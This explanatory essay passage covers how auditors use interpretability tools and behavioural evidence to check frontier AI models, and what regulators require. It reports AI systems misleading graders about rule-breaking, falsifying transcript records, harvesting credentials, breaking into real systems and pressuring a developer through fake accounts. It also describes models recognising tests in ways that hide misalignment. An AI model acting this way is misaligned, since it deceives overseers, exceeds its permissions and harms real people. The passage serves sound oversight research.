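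They also tried a method closer to patching, replacing the model's activation with the reconstruction from the edited description. This had no effect in Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For Haiku, however, the researchers used a layer where earlier work had already located the planning. The failure in Opus 4.6 may only mean that they patched the wrong layer, or that the plan was spread over several tokens.

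In another experiment, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the description of the reward so that even numbers brought a penalty, and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd answers, so it probably changed something the model used to choose. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

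### How they invent content

The descriptions contain many false statements. For example, the autoencoder's description of a passage about Korean historical records included a false claim that the passage mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Such errors were usually related to the passage's subject, and claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations. Claims that reappeared at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. But the rate of false claims hardly changed during training, so longer training may not solve the problem.

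Researchers can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but not a claim about what the model believes, which is usually what an auditor wants to know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes and test them with another method, as they did with the tool that returned 492. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could also make inferences of its own and describe something that isn't in the activation, which a linear probe has much less capacity to do.

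Activation oracles have a similar weakness. An auditor can ask an oracle a specific question, such as whether the model represents its situation as a test, but the question can suggest an answer. In the researchers' own tests, rewording the question changed oracles' scores by up to 10%. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced an unfounded theory about memorable brand names.

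In the harder version of the 2025 exercise, agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the model's hidden objective without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The text used to train the natural language autoencoder never mentioned the invented Oxford study, but some of its descriptions named the study, presumably because both copies in the autoencoder started from the model that had learned about it.

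This is an impressive result, with some qualifications. The researchers chose a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found the relevant feature there. An autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model yielded no mention of reward models, and a real auditor wouldn't have known which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, the search worked well by itself and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder mainly helped agents connect individual biases to a common cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of biases they found.

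The method also takes a lot of compute. Describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Auditors have to choose which parts to read, and may choose the wrong ones.

### Audits for evaluation awareness

In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the measured rate of misalignment for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This is probably the clearest case of interpretability changing the conclusion of a real audit, since an auditor with only the behavioural results might have believed the 0%.

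The audit found a problem with the test but didn't fully explain it. It didn't expose a secretly dangerous model, and according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the steered model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. The 8% isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves with real users, because it depends on which vector was used and how strongly. The vector may also have caused some of the misbehaviour through effects other than reducing the model's awareness of being tested.

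For Opus 4.6, the auditors used natural language autoencoders to look for awareness of being tested that the model didn't express. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning in one transcript never mentioned a test. But an autoencoder's description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

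To measure how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the model as aware if any description clearly indicated a test. Because one such description is enough, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per token would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

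The researchers could not directly verify what the model believed, so they checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher in tests than in real use, rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness, and fell when they steered away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in all of them. These checks support using the measure to compare tests, but not to determine how strongly a model suspects it is being tested in any one of them.

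The measure also misses cases. In the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. Most of the 50 random tokens fell outside the short passage where the model wrote that it was being tested, and even tokens next to that passage showed no sign of awareness. A transcript may therefore pass this check even when the model was aware of being tested.

Later system cards report more awareness. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, and that the effect on behaviour has so far been modest. Test awareness seemed to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The 43% counts only transcripts that the judge scored 6 or more out of 10. As cheema explains, scores from 2 to 5 cover both weak evidence of awareness and awareness unconnected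 to anything the model does. The other 57% could therefore include many transcripts in which the model knew about the test, and a reader can't tell how many.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in the institute's pre-release testing, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This is compatible with the 43%, since the tests were different and a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. But at that rate, auditors would have only about four unsuspecting runs in every 100 to compare with the rest. To learn how much the suspicion affects the model's behavior, they would have to change it, with more realistic tests or by steering.

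### Investigating incidents

After an incident, internal evidence can help investigators distinguish a mistake from an attempt to mislead. During training, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model wrote the line to mislead a grader, not through carelessness, although it had not written down that intention.

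*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of that model's system card, describes more serious episodes. In some of them, the model searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials. The summary reports that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time. This evidence is correlational, and the features might also respond to the subject of computer security. An investigator could test this by suppressing the features and rerunning the episode.

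In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four such incidents. An earlier, quicker search had missed the transcripts containing the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for others. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found nothing else of similar severity. The scan searched the text of the transcripts. Using natural language autoencoders would have required far too much compute at that scale.

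Anthropic combined several methods to explain what the models did. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes resampling experiments in which clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. When the investigators questioned the model partway through, it acknowledged the risk just after deciding to publish a software package, then less and less after that. It also acknowledged the risk more when they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

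Anthropic also listed natural language autoencoders among its methods, but warned that they can invent content. In noze's account, the causal evidence comes from changing the situation rather than the activations. Before this assessment, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had blamed poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The last two describe how the models reasoned and acted, which can help prevent another incident but does not explain the mechanism.

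In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

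The institute's own researchers recreated the test in simulation and questioned the model about it, neither of which requires white-box access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

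Newer Claude models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Improved training may be the cause, or the models may have recognised the test. Auditors could investigate by steering a newer model against evaluation awareness, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, while running the recreated test. If the attacks returned, and steering with other vectors of the same strength didn't also bring them back, test recognition would become the more likely explanation.

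## Judging what an audit has shown

Regulators and outside reviewers usually can't rerun an audit's experiments, so they have to judge from the report how much the auditors established. It helps to separate three claims: that the auditors found a problem, that they found none, and that none exists.

Auditors need only one well-supported case to show that they found a problem. They don't need to know how many others they missed, but they must rule out a false alarm, and a wide search makes false alarms likely. If they check for 20 unrelated faults, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a faultless model has a 64% chance of failing at least one check. The best protection is evidence from outside the method, such as the training data that explained why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian.

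An audit may find no problem because its search was poor, so a reader needs to know what the auditors examined and how often their method finds a problem that is really there. For example, Anthropic's first search for cases of Claude models breaking into real systems covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set that contained one of the four incidents. The much larger scan that followed found all four again. This is useful but limited evidence that the scan is reliable, since one that catches only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four.

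The claim that a model has no problems covers every prompt and situation, including those nobody tested, so auditors can't confirm it by observation. At most they can argue that a hidden problem is unlikely and would do limited harm if it existed.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a reader thinks, before an audit, that a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective. The auditors' method detects 60% of hidden objectives and raises a false alarm on 5% of models without one. (All these numbers are invented.) Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden objective, and the method misses 40 of them. It also passes 855 of the 900 normal models. So 895 models get a clean result, and 40 of those have a hidden objective:

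$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.045.$$

The clean result lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to about 4.5%. If the method detects only 20% of hidden objectives, the chance falls to about 8.6%.

| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
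| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 69% |

The last column shows why an alarm needs confirming. Even when a method detects 99% of hidden objectives, almost a third of its alarms are false, because normal models are much more common and 5% of them trigger an alarm.

Readers will disagree about the 10%. Auditors can avoid that argument by publishing the two error rates, so that readers can calculate how much a clean result should change their own estimates. Here a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42, which lowers an estimate of 30% to about 15% and an estimate of 1% to about 0.4%.

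A second method helps if it makes different mistakes. If two methods each detect 60% of hidden objectives and their errors are independent, negative results from both would lower the 10% to about 1.9%. If they miss the same models and raise the same false alarms, the second adds no information. Two behavioural tests might well miss the same models, since a model that recognises one test could recognise the other.

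### Why the detection rate is hard to know

Researchers measure detection rates on models with planted behaviours, usually only a few. If a method finds 12 of 20 planted objectives, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. The chance of a hidden objective after a clean result could then be anywhere from 7.0%, at the low end of that interval, to 2.2%, at the high end, even if planted objectives are exactly like natural ones.

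Natural objectives may be harder to detect than planted ones, because fine-tuning may leave traces that a gradually formed objective wouldn't, and people can only plant behaviours they have thought of. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the 60% detection rate holds for natural objectives and that the method can't detect them at all. The average detection rate is then 30%, and a clean result only lowers the 10% prior to about 7.6%.

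Tests on planted biases could also underestimate a method, because an objective that influenced much of what a model did might be easier to find than a narrow bias planted in a model trained not to confess. Researchers have too few confirmed natural cases to say which effect is larger. They could learn something by running a method on saved copies of older models whose faults were discovered in other ways, and counting how many of those faults it finds.

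An average can also hide large differences between behaviours, as the results for activation oracles in AuditBench showed. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a separate experiment on normal models, which AuditBench did not include. Even if 20 normal models produced no false alarms, that result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%.

### How technical limits affect an audit's conclusions

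An auditor can report each experiment accurately and still give readers the wrong impression, because the limits of patching and related methods are easy to leave out of a summary.

| Limit | What the auditor can say | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimates miss some components | No single unpatched component is likely to have an effect above a stated size | The unpatched components have little effect together |
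| A dictionary or autoencoder doesn't fully reconstruct the activations | None of the features or descriptions examined pointed to the objective | The activations contain no sign of it |
| The prompts cover few situations | The explanation held on these prompts | It holds for other wordings, or for a trigger nobody tried |
| The experiments used a smaller stand-in model | The method worked on the stand-in | It works on the released model |

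These gaps can be large. A hundred components with effects of 0.04 logits each would all fall below a threshold of 0.05, but together they could add up to 4 logits, as much as the whole preference for "Paris" in the capitals example. If a backdoor responds to one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including one that triggers it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 million prompts.

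Reconstruction error is harder to translate into a risk. An autoencoder that captures 80% of the variation in a model's activations doesn't necessarily detect 80% of hidden objectives, because an important objective might account for very little of the variation. Auditors would have to measure the detection rate separately, with planted objectives.

When an auditor studies a small model in place of the released one, the released model may compute the behaviour differently, and the method may work less well on it. The auditor can reduce both uncertainties by using results from the small model to make predictions about the released model, then testing a few of them.

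### What a report should disclose

No standard exists for what makes an audit of a frontier model rigorous, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, an article in Scientific American. A reader could reasonably expect a report to state the following:

- the exact version of the model, and how its instructions, safeguards and numerical precision differed from what users get
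- every property the auditors searched for, in testable terms, including those they didn't find
- how they chose the prompts or transcripts, and what share of the relevant ones they examined
- detection rates for each type of planted behaviour and the false-alarm rate on normal models, with the number of cases behind each
- how often the model appeared to recognise a test, and how they measured this
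- which components they patched exactly, which they only estimated, and the ceiling on missed effects
- how much of the activations their tools failed to reconstruct, and what happened when they patched that remainder
- the faithfulness of any proposed circuit, the method of removal, and the results on new prompts
- controls with random directions or random components
- which results came from a stand-in, and what they confirmed on the real model
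- checks that failed or gave no clear answer
- what access they asked for and didn't get, who paid them, and who could edit or redact the text

Some of this information could help an attacker or a competitor. Auditors who withhold it can at least describe what they left out and say whether their conclusion depends on it.

### Where interpretability fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, divided into claims with evidence for each. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this form. One of its eight claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Three of the four claims supporting it concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and the training of the models the report covers. These three correspond roughly to the 10% in the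 worked example. The fourth is the alignment assessment, which provides the clean result.

Evidence from activations would mostly belong in the alignment assessment, so the case doesn't depend on interpretability alone. Other claims in the case concern what would happen if the assessment missed something, and whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. But the assessment could be weaker than it looks. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

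A reviewer should judge whether a conclusion is true separately from whether the evidence supports it. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report (METR, 2026). It agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. For example, the staff survey that Anthropic cited was too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. A regulator who saw only the shared conclusion would have thought the original report much stronger than it was.

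### Levels of access

What auditors can check depends on what the developer lets them see and do.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural (black-box) | Answers to queries | Staged scenarios, automated questioning, resampling |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, staff, perhaps training data | Tracing a fault to its source, checking how tests were built |
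| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as logits | Precise measurement of small changes in the output |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | Probes, steering, activation patching, fine-tuning |

White-box access doesn't require a copy of the weights. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, or send experiments to a service like NDIF's.

A higher level of access also doesn't always include the lower ones. An auditor might have confidential documents and long interviews with staff but no permission to run the model, while someone running an open-weight model on their own computers may have access to every activation but know nothing about the training data.

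### What outside evaluators have had in practice

Most outside reviews of frontier models have used documents and behavioural evidence. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026, four developers let METR test their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that future assessments need clearer standards for what developers disclose to the assessor and to the public.

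In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed on METR's behalf the safety case described above, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they examined no activations, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

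The terms had changed by the time that review appeared. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, but METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so and whether METR's findings depend on what was removed.

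Access on these terms might allow white-box experiments, but the first results, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), were about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. They still have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

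The deeper access led to a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Krywko quotes two critics of placing evaluators inside companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people more than documents, but worries that auditors will befriend the staff they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company couldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

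### The OpenAI agent incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their evidence: about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought, more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and conversations with OpenAI's staff.

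The investigators did not use activations. They couldn't even query the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI said it had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's report and OpenAI's own for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them in either.

Activations might have been useful here because the transcripts weren't fully reliable. Some of the agents had learned to make the record show a different command from the one they ran, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of this trick. A researcher with access to the model could recompute the activations by running it over a transcript, even if nobody had saved them at the time. However, many of these transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the recomputed activations would be slightly wrong wherever the text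 was incomplete or false.

The investigators' check for missing transcripts is a good model for other audits. They took 100 random messages, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also disclose that they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and that these agents made errors that took some time to catch.

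OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. In the comments on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader objected to this narrow scope and to analysing the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to see more data. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

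METR had already set out what such an investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the ability to run the models, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. More thorough investigations would include ablation, which here means retraining without some of the data, not removing components. Activations are not on the list, so METR, like developers, has treated them as optional.

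### Why developers limit access

Anthropic says it keeps some information private because the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, like details of compute and training. The company described its redactions in November as an attempt to avoid accelerating other developers. White-box access adds the risk that the weights will leak. A patching experiment that locates the components behind a model's refusals could also show someone how to disable those refusals.

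Outside experiments also take up GPUs, and staff time whenever the visitors need help with the software.

Some of these problems have partial solutions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information even within METR. Secure hardware can let auditors run agreed experiments without seeing the weights. These measures help less with commercial secrets, because an auditor may need to understand how a model was trained to interpret a result, and can't easily explain the result in public without revealing something about the training.

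### Whether anyone can verify what governments ask for

More access would help only to a limited extent. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that models have no hidden objectives or other dangerous tendencies, and that behavioural tests can't provide this evidence. If a model conceals an objective during every test, its results will look the same as those of a model without that objective.

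In the worked example, this would mean that the method raises an alarm on 5% of models whether or not they have a hidden objective, so a clean result would leave the 10% unchanged. The argument is sound for a model that hides its objective perfectly, but most models probably don't. Agents that could only talk to the models in AuditBench still found the planted behaviour in about a third of runs. Behavioural tests therefore give some evidence about hidden objectives, though least about the models that are best at hiding them. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such tests are often adequate for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased against a particular group.

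They also concede that interpretability can't yet close the gap. They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer makes a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and supports it in three ways:

1. A probe predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal. Given one prompt that does and one that doesn't, it must score the right one higher at least 95% of the time.
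2. A patching experiment identifies components whose removal makes the model refuse much less often.
3. A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the mechanism appeared during that training.

An outside verifier would repeat all three checks on secure hardware, using about a day of computation on one high-end GPU, and would publish the results even if the checks failed. That is too little computation for an exhaustive sweep of a large model but plenty for gradient estimates and exact patches of the leading candidates. Seth and Sankarapu think the first two checks are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They consider full patching of models with 405 billion or more parameters not yet feasible on secure hardware.

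The objection they take most seriously is that the trial could replace weak behavioural evidence with weak mechanistic evidence that only looks more scientific. A probe can give the same result twice and still measure something irrelevant, and a developer could train a model to pass. They answer that the three checks are unlikely to fail in the same way. But if all three use the same kind of prompts, a bad choice of prompts would affect them all.

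The trial also tests a different question from the one that motivates it. Auditors can use a list of prompts to test whether a model refuses certain requests, but no such list settles whether a model has a hidden objective. A successful trial would therefore show that outsiders can reproduce mechanistic evidence, but not that the evidence can rule out a hidden objective.

### What laws and bills require

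Neither the EU nor California gives independent auditors a general right to examine activations. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce serious risks. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. That access could extend to white-box work, but only at the Commission's request.

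The EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, is more specific about outside evaluation. Under it, developers of these models should use independent external evaluators unless, for example, they can't find qualified ones, and should give evaluators adequate access. What counts as adequate depends on the evaluation.

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents. They must also say how far third parties took part in the assessments, but they don't have to involve any. Seth and Sankarapu contrast the law with SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024 that would have required outside safety checks.

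Seth and Sankarapu compare the access each law's evidence seems to require with the access evaluators can usually get. They think new access arrangements could close the gap for Article 55, but that SB 53's claims about catastrophic risk require access evaluators don't currently have. They acknowledge that these ratings are partly their own judgement about what evaluators ought to be able to obtain.

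None of the main proposals in Congress had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three that would create a federal regulator and set up evaluations: the FRONTIER Act; the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model; and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

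The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards internal access, but working at the company's offices wouldn't by itself give government evaluators white-box access. To run a patching experiment, they would also need permission to change the model's activations, software that can make those changes, and time on the GPUs that hold the model.
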